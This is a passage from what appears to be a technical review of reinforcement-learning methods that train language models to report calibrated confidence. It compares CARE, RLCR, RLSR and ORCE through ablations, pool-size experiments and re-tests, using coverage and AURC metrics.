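| No uniqueness bonus | 30.2% | 51.6% | 0.132 | 0.335 | 59.7% |
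| No entropy bonus | 20.1% | 37.5% | 0.147 | 0.343 | 60.2% |

In the run without coverage rewards, varied scores raised coverage at a strict tolerance but did not improve the ranking as a whole. C@5 was 16.3%, well above RLCR's 0.8%, but AURC was 0.193, the same as RLCR's. With the coverage rewards, AURC was 0.147 or better, even when one of the bonuses was missing.

The bonuses may also hurt performance on the other domains, where removing either one raised accuracy by at least six points and improved AURC.

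The fixed-threshold argument does not explain why the coverage rewards matter so much more than the squared error. Suppose two answers swap confidences, so that the one more likely to be right gets the higher number. At equal weight, a small swap of this kind increases the coverage reward more than the squared-error reward only if the confidences are more than 0.5 from the threshold. In training, the squared error contributed about twice as much to the advantages as the coverage rewards over the first 50 steps, and about the same amount after that. Yet removing the squared error did no clear harm, while removing the coverage rewards cut C@5 by 26 points.

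No run used the coverage rewards with both bonuses removed, so it is unknown whether confidence would then cluster at 0 and 1. No run added the bonuses to RLCR with the squared error at its usual weight. The version without coverage rewards kept the squared error at one fifth of that weight, so a scoring rule with bonuses for variety might do better than 16.3%.

The exponent in the threshold reward mattered less. With plain distance instead of squared distance, C@5 was 36.1%, AURC was 0.137, and AURC on the other domains improved from 0.377 to 0.349.

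### How many answers to compare

CARE's results depended heavily on which answers went into the pool:

| Pool | Answers | C@5 | C@10 | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 32 | 0% | 33.3% | 0.199 |
| One processor, 12 questions | 384 | 42.4% | 52.9% | 0.125 |
| All six processors, 72 questions | 2,304 | 28.7% | 54.3% | 0.133 |
| Answers saved from earlier steps | 5,000 | 0% | 33.3% | 0.243 |
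| Answers saved from earlier steps | 10,000 | 0% | 33.3% | 0.339 |

Rodriguez and Rohrbach attribute the failure with 32 answers to noise in the threshold. A tolerance of 5% allows one error only if the user accepts at least 20 answers, and a tolerance of 1% allows no errors in a pool of 32. A pool from one question also contains no information about which questions are harder.

The bonuses probably added to the problem. If this run kept the 100 bins, even a lone answer in a bin made up 1/32 of the pool, about three times the even share of 1/100. Every answer then received an entropy bonus of −1, which GRPO cancels because it is the same for every rollout. The uniqueness bonus still had an effect, but it pushed apart the confidences of answers to the same question, which should often be similar. This run therefore doesn't isolate the effect of noise in the threshold.

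The paper attributes the poor results with larger buffers to answers from older versions of the model. That explanation is less convincing, because 5,000 answers cover about two of the 208 training steps if the processors share a buffer, and about 13 if they do not. With 10,000 saved answers, AURC was 0.339, worse than the roughly 0.267 that random ordering would give at that model's accuracy. A small delay is not an obvious cause of confidence scores that are worse than random.

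These Qwen comparisons appear to use one training run per setting. Rodriguez and Rohrbach report no error bars, and they generate answers deterministically at test time, which removes sampling noise but not variation between training runs. It is therefore uncertain whether the 384 or the 2,304 pool is better, especially since the larger pool did better at a tolerance of 10%.

### A smaller model

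Rodriguez and Rohrbach repeated the comparison with Gemma 4 E2B, which has 2.3 billion effective parameters, and averaged two seeds. After HotpotQA training, in-domain C@5 was 58.2% for CARE and 0% for RLCR, but C@10 was 93.6% for CARE and 92.3% for RLCR, so ties again account for much of the C@5 gap. After mathematics training, CARE's C@5 was 0.7% and its C@10 was 37.7%, while RLCR scored 0% on both.

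The results on other domains were mixed. After mathematics training, CARE had the better C@5 (8.8% against 4.9%) and RLCR the better C@10 (33.1% against 26.2%). After HotpotQA training, RLCR had the better C@5 (7.8% against 5.0%) and CARE the better C@10 (18.5% against 14.1%). CARE was slightly more accurate in every case.

### The re-tests of RLSR and ORCE

The re-test of RLSR contradicts its original results. Both experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of mathematics problems and averaged AURC over the same three benchmarks, but they reached opposite rankings:

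| | Luo and colleagues | Rodriguez and Rohrbach |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained for RLSR | a small added set | all |
| RLCR model | retrained in the same way as RLSR | released by Damani and colleagues |
| RLSR's AURC | 0.24 | 0.217 |
| RLCR's AURC | 0.26 | 0.193 |

Both methods did better in the re-test, but RLCR improved by 0.067 and RLSR by only about 0.02. The reversal therefore comes mainly from a stronger RLCR model, which fits the earlier suspicion that RLSR's advantage depends on short or limited training. The re-test may also have disadvantaged RLSR. Luo and colleagues ranked 1,536 answers at a time with no separate reward for correctness, while CARE's setup uses pools of 384 and includes a correctness reward. Rodriguez and Rohrbach do not say which of these settings they used for RLSR. They also appear to have trained it without the variety bonuses, which could help keep promising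 answers from tying at 1.

To compare the rewards alone, Rodriguez and Rohrbach put Li and colleagues' rank-correlation reward into GRPO, where confidence and answers are trained together. The ORCE result is therefore weaker evidence about the original method. The adapted version reached the highest in-domain accuracy on mathematics, 75.0%, but its AURC of 0.236 was close to the 0.250 expected from random ordering.
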